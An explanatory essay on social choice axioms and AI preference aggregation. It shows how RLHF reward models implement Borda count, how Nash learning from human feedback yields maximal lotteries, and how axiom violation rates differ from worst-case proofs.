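# How well axioms predict the behavior of preference aggregation in AI

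## Voting rules, axioms and how AI training combines preferences

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of many people into one result: a winner, a ranking, a set of probabilities, or a numerical score for each option. Elections do this with ballots. Companies that build AI language models do it when they ask people which of two answers they prefer and then train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. The choice of method matters mainly when people disagree, because different methods can then produce different results from the same opinions.

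Social choice theory is the mathematical study of these methods. It compares them largely by axioms, which are properties that a method must have whatever preferences it receives. The field took its modern form in the 1950s, when Kenneth Arrow proved that, for three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets a certain short list of attractive axioms. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have since applied this approach to language models, and several of their theorems have the form "the standard training method violates this axiom". If such a theorem is correct, what does it imply about the method's results on the preferences people actually have?

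Whether a method satisfies an axiom logically implies little about how it usually behaves. Five people can rank three alternatives in 7,776 ways (six possible rankings each, so 6⁵). A proof that a method satisfies an axiom has to cover all 7,776 cases, but a single case is enough to show that it fails, and that case may be common or may never arise. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting and auction mechanisms, likewise object that axiomatic guarantees are typically worst-case and ignore how real data are distributed. They think a designer who relies on such guarantees may reject a mechanism that does well on realistic data, or trust one that breaks down when the data shift or people start to game it.

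The axiom violation rate would fill the gap. It is the share of profiles, drawn from a stated source, on which a method's output violates an axiom. Measuring it requires exact definitions of the methods and the axioms.

### Profiles and rules

Alternatives are the options people choose between, such as candidates in an election or a language model's possible responses to a prompt. A preference profile lists every voter's preferences over the alternatives. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into a winner, a ranking, a lottery (a probability distribution over the alternatives) or a reward function that gives each alternative a score. When people vote, the aggregation rule is usually called a voting rule.

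*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how far voting rules can diverge, with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank the alternatives A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. In head-to-head comparisons, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a majority cycle, in which every alternative loses to another even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Five voting rules give the following results on this profile.

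- Plurality counts first places. B has nine, A eight and C six, so B wins.
- The Borda count gives an alternative one point for every alternative that a voter places below it, and adds up the points over voters. C gets 25, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.
- The Copeland rule scores each alternative by the number of others it beats by majority. Each beats exactly one, so all three tie.
- The Kemeny rule returns the ranking that disagrees least with the voters, counting one disagreement whenever a voter orders a pair the other way. The ranking B, C, A has 30 disagreements, and the next best, C, A, B, has 32.
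- A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. It puts probability 7/11 on B, 3/11 on A and 1/11 on C.

The lottery, the least familiar of these, can be checked using margins. The margin between two alternatives is the number of voters who prefer one minus the number who prefer the other. Against a rival who always picks A, the lottery draws B with weight 7, which loses to A by one vote; C with weight 1, which beats A by seven; and A itself with weight 3, which ties. The weighted loss and gain are both 7, so they cancel. The same happens against B and C, so no rival can beat the lottery on average.

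C wins under Borda, and B wins under plurality and Kemeny. Conitzer and colleagues point out that A wins under instant runoff, which removes the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and counts again.

Of the five rules above, all but plurality need only the pairwise shares P(a ≻ b), the fraction of voters who prefer a to b. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two profiles that show why plurality needs more. In the first, a third of the voters rank the alternatives 1, 2, 3, a third 2, 1, 3, and a third 3, 1, 2. In the second, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and one third 3, 2, 1. The pairwise shares are identical, but the three alternatives get equal shares of first places in the first profile, while alternative 1 gets two thirds of them in the second. This matters for AI because the usual training data consist only of pairwise comparisons.

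### Three axioms

Pareto optimality, also called unanimity, is the mildest of the common requirements. If every voter prefers A to B, the rule must rank A above B. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, note that every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting. Borda does so because each voter who places A above B gives A more points than B, so A has the higher total if every voter does this.

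A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority comparisons, and a rule is Condorcet consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Plurality is not Condorcet consistent. Suppose four voters rank the alternatives in the order A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. Plurality elects A with four first places, although B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3.

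Pairwise majority consistency extends Condorcet consistency from winners to whole rankings. If the pairwise majorities form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking. Copeland does, because the top alternative beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on. Kemeny does too, because the majority ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can have fewer disagreements. A maximal lottery doesn't give a ranking, but it is Condorcet consistent because it puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner when one exists. Borda satisfies neither Condorcet consistency nor pairwise majority consistency.

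Both majority axioms are conditional. The 23-voter profile has no Condorcet winner and no majority ranking, so no rule can violate either axiom there. How often a rule violates such an axiom therefore depends on how often the axiom's condition holds and how often the rule violates the axiom when it does.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

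First, annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Next, the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, r. Finally, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. This step normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities.

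Aggregation happens in the middle step. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers a to b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

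Loss(r) = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), summed over all recorded comparisons.

A comparison adds little to the loss when the winner already scores well above the loser, and a lot when the loser scores higher. Ge and colleagues observe that this approach suits annotators who are noisy observers of one common truth, which the scores then estimate. When annotators disagree because their values differ, the same calculation works as a vote, whether or not anyone intended it to.

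Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the voting rule is Borda count, because the fitted reward scores rank the responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The reward model is trained on everyone's pooled choices and never receives the annotators' identities, so the fitting procedure has only the share P(a ≻ b) for each pair.

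The argument is short. Assume unlimited data, with every pair of responses equally common. If one raises the score of response a slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) − Σ P(a ≻ b), both sums running over all other responses b.

At the minimum, this rate must be zero for every response. The left-hand sum is the number of wins the model predicts for *a* if it meets each other response once, and the right-hand sum is the number of wins observed in the data. So at the minimum, each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. The observed wins of *a* are its Borda count divided by the number of voters, since each voter gives *a* one Borda point for every response they rank below it.

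We still need to show that scores and wins rank the responses in the same order. Adding one half to both sides, for a's imaginary contest against itself, makes a's predicted wins equal to f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c. This function is the same for every response and strictly increasing, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins.

This derivation does not assume that people behave as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The identity is much older than AI. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace it to Ernst Zermelo and count Bradley and Terry among those who later rediscovered it.

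The theorem assumes that each response can take any score independently of the others, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters and may be unable to represent every ranking. If one response wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum at finite scores, because raising that response's score always lowers the loss further. Siththaranjan and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and the theorem still holds. The voting rule also depends on the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the split of opinion on each pair with a single majority label. A response's "observed wins" are then the number of others it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score, so the same loss function produces a different voting rule.

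### A majority choice that Borda does not select

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with five people who rank three colours from best to worst. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

Under Borda, red gets two points from each of the first two people and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets none from the first two and two from each of the other three, for a total of 6. Green gets 2. Red therefore wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. Blue is also the Condorcet winner, beating both red and green 3 to 2, and plurality, Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery all select it.

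The Bradley-Terry model ranks red first. With green's score fixed at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue.

| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red preferred to blue | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Red preferred to green | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Blue preferred to green | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Every prediction in the right-hand column is wrong, and the model predicts that a majority prefers red to blue when the majority actually prefers blue. However, each colour's predicted wins add up to the same total as its observed wins. Red's predicted wins are 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40, and its observed wins are 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40. Blue's total is 1.20 in both cases, and green's is 0.40. A single score per colour cannot reproduce all three observed shares, so minimizing the loss matches only the totals.

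Reinforcement learning can then widen a modest lead. With the KL penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β·r), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the three colours start out equally likely, β = 1 gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%, while β = 10 gives red about 95%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked that this happens in actual training. They generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons from the five-person population and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favourite colour. After RLHF without a KL penalty, the model gave red a probability close to one. When they removed green and kept only red and blue, the model gave nearly all the probability to blue. That reversal violates another of Arrow's axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of two alternatives to depend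 only on how voters order those two. The experiment is tiny, and they chose the population to produce the effect, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real preferences look like this.

It is also debatable whether red is a bad answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call it counterintuitive and argue that an alignment method should respect the majority. But nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options over those that win pairwise comparisons. Some would see this as a merit in a system that has to serve everyone, though the usual objection is that it also favours bland answers. A proof that Borda violates Condorcet consistency shows that profiles like this one exist, but not that the majority's favourite is the better choice in them.

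Red's victory also depends on how often the developer sampled each response. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for comparisons in which some responses appear more often than others. A response's Borda score is then its chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn competitor, so common competitors count for more. For the five people, red ranks ahead of blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Below that share, the fitted scores rank blue first and the axiom violation disappears, even though the five people's preferences are the same.

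### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Because the preference model does not have to place responses on a single scale, it can represent a cycle. In the ideal case, its estimates also do not depend on how often each response appeared in the data, so the share of green in the sample would no longer matter.

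Training then becomes a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, meaning a language model with its own probabilities of giving each response. Each policy draws a response to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers that player's response. The two payoffs always add up to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. The method looks for the policy π whose worst result against any opponent π′ is as good as possible:

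π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The solution of the game played for win probabilities is a maximal lottery. Let M(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a) be the majority margin as a share of the voters. If nobody is indifferent, P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to one, so P(a ≻ b) = ½ + ½·M(a, b), and a player's expected payoff is one half plus half the expected margin. Halving the payoffs and adding a constant do not change which policy is best, so this game has the same solution as the game played for majority margins, which is a maximal lottery by definition. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the general case, in which an indifferent person counts as half a win for each side. Comparison data will fit this convention if indifferent annotators choose at random.

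In the five-person example, the game's equilibrium is to always answer blue. A player who does this wins with probability 0.6 against red and against green, and ties against blue, so any policy that sometimes answers red or green loses to it on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model with a self-play method of this family, and it converged to blue whether or not green was among the options.

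The self-play method also differs from RLHF when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks the colours red, blue, green, a second ranks them green, red, blue, and a third ranks them blue, green, red. Each colour beats one other by two to one, and all three have the same Borda count. In the same experiments, the self-play method gave each colour about a third of the probability. RLHF put all the probability on one colour, green in that run, and the paper attributes the choice of colour to the randomness of training.

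The lottery randomizes only when majorities conflict, so it is not a form of proportional representation. Kim and colleagues consider a population split almost evenly between two alternatives, with a fraction ½ + ε preferring one and ½ − ε preferring the other. However small ε is, both RLHF and Nash learning, without a KL penalty, give the slightly larger group its preferred response every time. In the colour example, the two people who rank red first likewise get nothing from the equilibrium.

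Like the correspondence with Borda, the correspondence with maximal lotteries is exact only under ideal conditions. Halpern and colleagues state it for a single prompt with a finite set of responses and no KL penalty. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players, which makes the equilibrium unique but pulls it towards the original model. For large language models, they only approximate this equilibrium, by training the model against a mixture of its current and original versions.

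The maximal lottery does not improve on Borda on every axiom. Kim and colleagues report that Borda satisfies monotonicity but maximal lotteries do not. Monotonicity requires that moving an alternative up in some voters' rankings, with everything else unchanged, never reduces its probability of selection.

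## Arguments for and against judging a rule by its axioms

Arrow's theorem set the pattern for judging rules by axioms. It concerns rules that turn a profile into a collective ranking. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's 1998 Nobel lecture, lists four conditions on such a rule when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters greater than one.

- Universal domain: the rule returns a ranking for every possible profile. The ranking must be complete, so that it compares every pair, and transitive, so that A stands above C whenever A stands above B and B above C.
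- Pareto optimality: the ranking respects every unanimous preference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: no voter's strict preferences always become the collective ones regardless of what the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies universal domain, Pareto optimality, independence and non-dictatorship together, though simple rules satisfy any three. The Borda count violates only independence. Majority voting on each pair violates only universal domain, because some sets of ballots produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Copying one voter's ballot violates only non-dictatorship, and a fixed ranking that ignores the ballots violates only Pareto optimality.

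The proof concerns a group of voters that can force one alternative above another. A group can force A above B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. By Pareto optimality, the whole electorate can force any alternative above any other.

A group's power over one pair of options extends to other pairs. Suppose a group can force A above B in the collective ranking. Take a profile in which its members rank A > B > C and everyone else puts B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B because the group can force it, and B above C because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it puts A above C. The outsiders may order A and C either way, and by independence only the voters' orderings of A and C can affect the collective order of those two. The group can therefore force A above C however the outsiders rank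 them. Similar profiles show that it can do the same for every pair.

If a group of two or more voters can decide every pair, some smaller part of it can too. Suppose the group is split into G and H, where G ranks A > B > C, H ranks B > C > A, and everyone outside the group ranks C > A > B. G and H both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, then G has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers C to A. If it does not, then it must put B above A, and H has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers A to B. Either way, a smaller group can decide one pair, and therefore every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single voter with this power, who is a dictator.

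The profile that splits the group has the same rotating pattern as the cycle of three colours described earlier. Universal domain allows the proof to use this profile. If voters never held rotating preferences, the proof would fail at this step.

### What a proof predicts

Arrow's theorem establishes that every non-dictatorial rule breaks one of the other conditions on some profile, but not how often it does so. Political scientists commonly compare voting systems in a table with a 1 where a system satisfies a criterion and a 0 where it doesn't. Since a single violation is enough for a 0, Nurmi (2010) concludes in *Applied Social Choice* that a 0 gives no information about how likely a violation is.

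A 1 supports the strong prediction that the axiom violation rate will be zero for every possible source of profiles. With a 0, the rate could be almost anything. If the 7,776 profiles in the earlier example are equally likely, a 0 means only that the rate is between 0.013%, for one bad profile, and 100%.

Nurmi's table rates twelve voting systems on nine criteria. All twelve score zero on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that criterion cannot help anyone choose among them. Some presumably violate it much more often than others, but a table of ones and zeros cannot show this. Nurmi therefore distinguishes several degrees of superiority. The strongest is when one system satisfies a criterion that the other violates. A weaker degree is when both violate it, but the second system fails on every profile where the first does and on others as well. The weakest is when the second system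 merely fails more often, either in a plausible probability model or in the political cultures that one cares about. Only this last kind of comparison predicts what someone who adopts a rule will see in practice.

Some violations also depend on very particular profiles. The no-show paradox occurs when a group of voters would get a better result by staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule is open to it, but Nurmi and Dan Felsenthal found some concrete examples hard to construct. One of these is for Young's method, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner. In the example, 39 voters hold eight different rankings of five candidates, and E wins. When ten more voters join, all ranking E first, D beats each of the other four candidates by 25 votes to 24. D therefore wins, and the ten new voters would have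 done better not to vote.

Nurmi suggests that a violation this hard to find has limited practical relevance, which is a guess, as Nurmi more or less admits. The time it takes two scholars to construct an example is some evidence about the structure of the problem, but it doesn't measure how often the violation occurs.

### Sen's criticisms

In the symposium comment *How to Judge Voting Schemes*, Sen (1995) argues that evaluation should run in two directions. The axiomatic method starts from isolated properties and works towards voting schemes. Evaluation can also start from a particular scheme, identify what is attractive or perverse about it, and turn the findings into properties for later axiomatic work. Borda's eighteenth-century case against plurality began in this second way, with dissatisfaction at the winners plurality produced. For a reward model, this would mean first looking at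 which responses the model scores highest when annotators disagree, then asking which axiom describes any problem found.

In the same note, Sen also objects to menu-independence, the assumption that a voter has one fixed ordering of the alternatives whatever set is on offer. Sen thinks this underestimates the importance of the act of voting itself, which can be a vote for x or a vote against y. The objection also applies to removing an alternative and checking for a reversal, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did with green, because this tests the rule only if people's preferences between the remaining options stay the same. Their five synthetic people had fixed preferences by construction. A real annotator may judge a blunt answer more kindly beside a rude one than beside a warm one, in which case a reversal could come from the annotator rather than the rule.

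In his Nobel lecture, Sen criticizes the informational basis of Arrow's theorem. Arrow excluded interpersonal comparisons of utility, meaning comparisons of how much different people gain or lose, because economists in the 1940s generally regarded them as meaningless. This leaves only each person's ranking of the options. Sen points out that voting provides this information, but that it is a poor basis for judging social welfare. Few people doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, but rankings cannot express this.

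Sen reports that Arrow's impossibility still holds when people rate the alternatives numerically, if each person uses a private scale that cannot be matched to anyone else's. A gain of ten points for one voter and one point for another then does not show that the first gains more, since either scale could be stretched without changing its meaning. The impossibility disappears once the rule may use even ordinal comparisons between people, such as "this person under A is worse off than that person under B". One can then rank alternatives by the position of whoever is worst off under each. This rule handles every profile of such information, respects unanimity, compares two alternatives without using information about a third, and has no dictator.

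On this diagnosis, some of RLHF's problems begin when the developer collects the data. Ordinary comparison data contain less information than full rankings, and a choice that barely matters to one annotator counts as much as a choice that matters greatly to another.

The obvious remedy is to ask people how strongly they feel, but a result in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) poses a serious obstacle to Sen's argument. A rule is strategy-proof if no group of voters can gain by misreporting its preferences. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that a strategy-proof rule that normally produces a clear winner can use only rankings. Suppose a voter honestly rates one candidate 8 out of 10 and the only rival 7. If the highest total wins, the voter does better to report 10 and 1, which misstates how strongly they feel. Sen would presumably reply that comparisons need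 not come from ballots. In the lecture, he cites work that infers well-being from spending patterns, questionnaires and living conditions, and argues that rough, partial comparisons are often enough. This is convincing for poverty, but it is less clear what one could observe about someone who has just read two versions of an email.

Sen still defends formal methods in the lecture, arguing that nobody could have anticipated Arrow's theorem by common sense, and has derived measures of poverty from axioms. Sen also argues that impossibility results do not show that the subject is hopeless, although they are often read that way. To single out one rule, a theorist adds axioms until only one rule satisfies them all, and one more axiom would leave no rule. A successful derivation is therefore always close to an impossibility. Sen thinks the important questions are whether the axioms are reasonable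 and how far they reach.

### Comparing rules by the domains on which axioms hold

Dasgupta and Maskin accept that no voting rule satisfies all their axioms on every domain, and ask which rule satisfies them on the most domains. A domain is a set of rankings that voters may hold, in any proportions. Dasgupta and Maskin study majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner. Besides Pareto optimality, their axioms include anonymity, which requires that all votes count equally, and neutrality, which requires that the rule treat all candidates alike. Decisiveness requires a clear winner, except in ties that almost never happen in a large electorate. Their independence axiom, which comes from John Nash rather than Arrow, requires that a winner still win after some of the losing candidates drop out.

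The central result first appeared in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008). Majority rule satisfies the axioms on a domain exactly when the domain contains no set of three rotating rankings, x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y. It satisfies them on every domain where another rule does, and each other rule fails them on some domain where majority rule satisfies them. In the 2020 paper, Dasgupta and Maskin add strategy-proofness to the axioms, which makes majority rule the only rule that satisfies all of them on any domain where they can hold together.

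They illustrate the problem with a stylized version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 35% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 25% rank Kasich > Rubio > Trump. Plurality elects Trump. A runoff between the top two elects Rubio. Majority rule elects Kasich, who beats Trump by 60 to 40 and Rubio by 65 to 35. All three groups rank Trump first or last, which is enough to rule out a majority cycle whatever the percentages. Cycles are also impossible if every voter prefers candidates closer to them on a left-right line.

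Comparing rules by the domains on which they satisfy Arrow's conditions improves on a table of ones and zeros, because one rule can do better than another even though both fail the conditions in general. But within each domain, a rule still either satisfies the conditions or fails them. Three alternatives have six possible rankings, which form two rotating sets of three. A domain without a cycle must exclude at least one ranking from each set, so it can contain at most four of the six. If 1% of voters hold a fifth ranking, the theorem no longer covers the electorate, even if the Condorcet winner is as secure as before. The comparison also assigns no probabilities to the domains or rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin support their claim that majority rule works in practice with an observation about voters, that Condorcet winners nearly always exist in ranked ballots from countries such as Australia.

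Whether a cycle-free domain is a sensible assumption also depends on the subject. Sen gives the example of dividing a cake among people who each want as much as possible. With three people, the division (2/3, 1/3, 0) loses to (0, 2/3, 1/3) by two votes to one. That division loses to (1/3, 0, 2/3), which loses to the first, both by the same margin. Sen expects far more coherence when a whole country is outraged at its government's failure to prevent a famine. Choices between AI responses presumably include disputes of both kinds.

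The choice of axioms matters as much as the choice of domain. In an earlier draft, *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1998) found that majority rule wins under one list of properties, but unanimity rule wins if independence replaces neutrality. Later, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Maskin called Arrow's independence condition "unjustifiably stringent" because it goes beyond what is necessary to stop spoiler candidates and makes a rule insensitive to how strongly voters feel. Maskin's modified condition allows the collective order of A and B to depend also on how many alternatives each voter ranks between them. With this change and some further axioms, the impossibility disappears and only the Borda count remains. The Borda count meets the new condition because a voter who ranks A above B with k alternatives between them adds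 k + 1 points to A's lead. Maskin had spent years defending majority rule on axiomatic grounds, but relaxing one axiom led him to the Borda count, which is the rule that a Bradley-Terry reward model implements.

### When a guarantee matters more than a frequency

A measured violation rate would be better than a theorem for predicting what a rule will do on ordinary ballots in the near future, but it would not be enough in at least three situations.

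One argument for judging a rule by its axioms is that someone can deliberately look for a profile on which the rule fails. A failure rate measured on honest data is a poor guide to how the rule will behave on data chosen by an interested party. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three evaluators think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the system takes the average, the first evaluator can report 0 and pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to the 3 they want. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6. The median never gives an evaluator a reason to lie if they only want the result to be close to their honest rating, however rare or common such evaluators are.

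Someone can also manipulate a rule by adding copies of an alternative. Independence of clones requires that adding a near-duplicate of one alternative not change whether another alternative wins. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but the Indian restaurant wins under plurality once someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them. Under Borda, a copy can instead help the option it duplicates. If the Indian restaurant is listed twice and everyone prefers its first entry to its second, the 52% rank Chinese, Indian 1, Indian 2, and the 48% rank Indian 1, Indian 2, Chinese. Per hundred voters, the Chinese restaurant gets 104 points and Indian 1 gets 148, so the minority wins by adding a copy of its own option. Whoever decides which responses the annotators compare could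 do the same, and the low frequency of the problem in past data would not protect against this.

The second situation is when a system makes a very large number of decisions. At a violation rate of one in a million, a committee that meets weekly will probably never see a violation, while a system that makes a billion decisions will produce about a thousand on average. A rule that satisfies the axiom produces none in either case. This argument is weaker than the one about attackers because it depends on how much harm each violation does, and a thousand wrong choices between nearly identical answers may not matter.

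In the third situation, the axiom states a right. Consider a rule that counts one group's votes at half weight. It breaks anonymity, and members of the group have a complaint even if the lower weight never changes a winner. Their complaint is about how the rule treats them, which an average over profiles does not measure. But the claim that a given axiom states a right needs an argument. Anonymity seems to state one in a general election, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that it should always apply to AI feedback, where some evaluators have more experience than others and some may be copying their colleagues.

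### Mishra's inference from impossibility to RLHF

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies two impossibility theorems to language models. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through RLHF while respecting democratic norms, and from Sen's liberal paradox (explained below) that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. Both inferences need more premises than the paper supplies.

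Mishra lists Pareto optimality, independence, transitivity and non-dictatorship as Arrow's axioms but omits universal domain. Without it the theorem is false, since an odd number of voters with left-right preferences can satisfy the other four by using majority voting. Applying the theorem to RLHF therefore requires assuming that annotators might hold any combination of rankings and that the rule must handle all of them. A developer may well accept this as a design goal. But the conclusion is then about the worst case, and the rule may still work for the developer's actual annotators.

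The premise that a rule must satisfy independence is even weaker. Mishra presents independence as something any reasonable rule should satisfy. Standard RLHF violates it because its reward scores follow the Borda count, and that violation is how RLHF avoids the dictator in Arrow's theorem. Mishra also describes respect for democratic norms as treating every annotator the same, which Borda does. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a developer from treating annotators equally, and anyone who thinks a democratic rule must also satisfy independence has to argue for it.

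Another error is to treat "no rule" as if it meant "no unique rule". Arrow proved that no rule meets all the conditions, not that several rules meet them with nothing to decide between them. Non-uniqueness is a real problem for developers, but it arises because reasonable rules give different results on the same profile, as five rules did with the 23 voters in the earlier example. Mishra gives another example, in which 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1 > 2 > 3, 45% rank them 2 > 3 > 1, and 25% rank them 3 > 1 > 2. According to Mishra, plurality selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. But plurality selects output 2, which has 45% of the first places, and majority rule selects nothing, because output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45, output 2 beats output 3 by 75 to 25, and output 3 beats output 1 by 70 to 30. The profile still supports the claim that rules disagree, because instant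 runoff would select output 1 where plurality selects output 2.

The liberal paradox is a conflict between Pareto optimality and a minimal form of personal liberty. Minimal liberty gives each of at least two people the final say over one pair of alternatives that differ only in that person's private affairs. Sen proved that no method of choice can respect both requirements on every profile. The original example, which Mishra mentions, involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most prefers that nobody reads the book, then that Prude reads it, then that Lewd does. Lewd most prefers that Prude reads it, then that Lewd does, then that nobody does. Prude has the final say between Prude reading and nobody reading, so nobody reading ranks above Prude reading. Lewd has the final say between Lewd reading and nobody reading, so Lewd reading ranks above nobody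 reading. But both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so Pareto optimality ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading. Every option now ranks below another, so none can be chosen.

Mishra's version has three statements about a political party: (1) that it is fascist, (2) that it is not, and (3) that its agenda is complicated. Annotator A ranks them 3 > 1 > 2, and annotator B ranks them 2 > 3 > 1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3, which puts 3 above 1, and between 2 and 3, which puts 2 above 3. The resulting ranking, 2 > 3 > 1, contains no contradiction and respects the only unanimous preference, 3 over 1. The paradox requires two people who each have the right to decide between a pair of statements, but this example gives both rights to B.

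Even if the example were repaired, it would be hard to see why liberty should give either annotator the final say, because what a single public model says about a political party isn't any annotator's private affair. The idea of a private affair fits better when each person has their own assistant and decides how it talks to them. The rights then conflict with unanimity only if people care enough about what other people's assistants say, as Prude and Lewd care about each other's reading. When nobody cares that much, everyone can have their way. Sen's theorem shows that any method violates either the rights or unanimity on some profile of preferences. Mishra concludes that every AI system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but the theorem doesn't support a claim about every user.

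Interpersonal comparisons can resolve Arrow's impossibility, but not the conflict between liberty and unanimity. Sen explains in the Nobel lecture that a person's claim to decide their own private affairs doesn't depend on wanting something more intensely than others do. Sen proposes letting liberty and unanimity limit each other, with priorities that take account of people's political values. A developer still has to decide what those priorities should be.

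Mishra's practical advice is sounder than the inference. Mishra proposes that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model at release, and that they build models for particular groups. Different rules can turn the same feedback into different models, so publishing the rule would be useful even without Arrow's theorem.

### Axioms as a tool for choosing a rule

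Conitzer and colleagues start from the same theorem. They take the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow to be that a rule based on rankings must give up some independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Many rules then become available, and they want developers to choose among them openly. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same set of responses, an explicit aggregation rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. Developers can then inspect the rule and replace it. This approach requires several people to evaluate each prompt, while their baseline version of RLHF needs one.

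They also argue that an axiom's importance depends on the setting. Their example is false-name-proofness, which requires that nobody can benefit by voting under several accounts. It is important in an internet vote but pointless in a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. They likewise consider independence of clones more important for chatbots than for restaurants, because a language model often produces several nearly identical responses.

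This seems the right way to use axioms, but it makes the case for each one depend on facts. The argument about clones holds only if near-duplicates are common enough in the comparison data to change which response wins. Conitzer and colleagues find it plausible that near-duplicates are common, but their position paper does not measure how common they are or whether they change the winner. They show that social choice theory has names for problems that AI developers will otherwise rediscover, but not how much a developer would lose by ignoring a particular axiom.

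Measuring how often a rule violates an axiom requires an axiom that a single decision can violate. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) propose such a definition. They describe a decision as a triple (x, f, y), in which the rule f turns the profile x into the outcome y, and an axiom divides all possible decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. Under this definition, "the rule must be Pareto-efficient" and "the outcome must be Pareto-optimal" are different axioms. If a rule ignores a unanimous preference on one profile in a million, every decision made with it violates the first axiom, because that axiom applies to the rule as a whole. Only a decision on such a profile violates the second. Social choice theorists usually prove statements of the first kind, whereas an axiom violation rate counts violations of the second kind.

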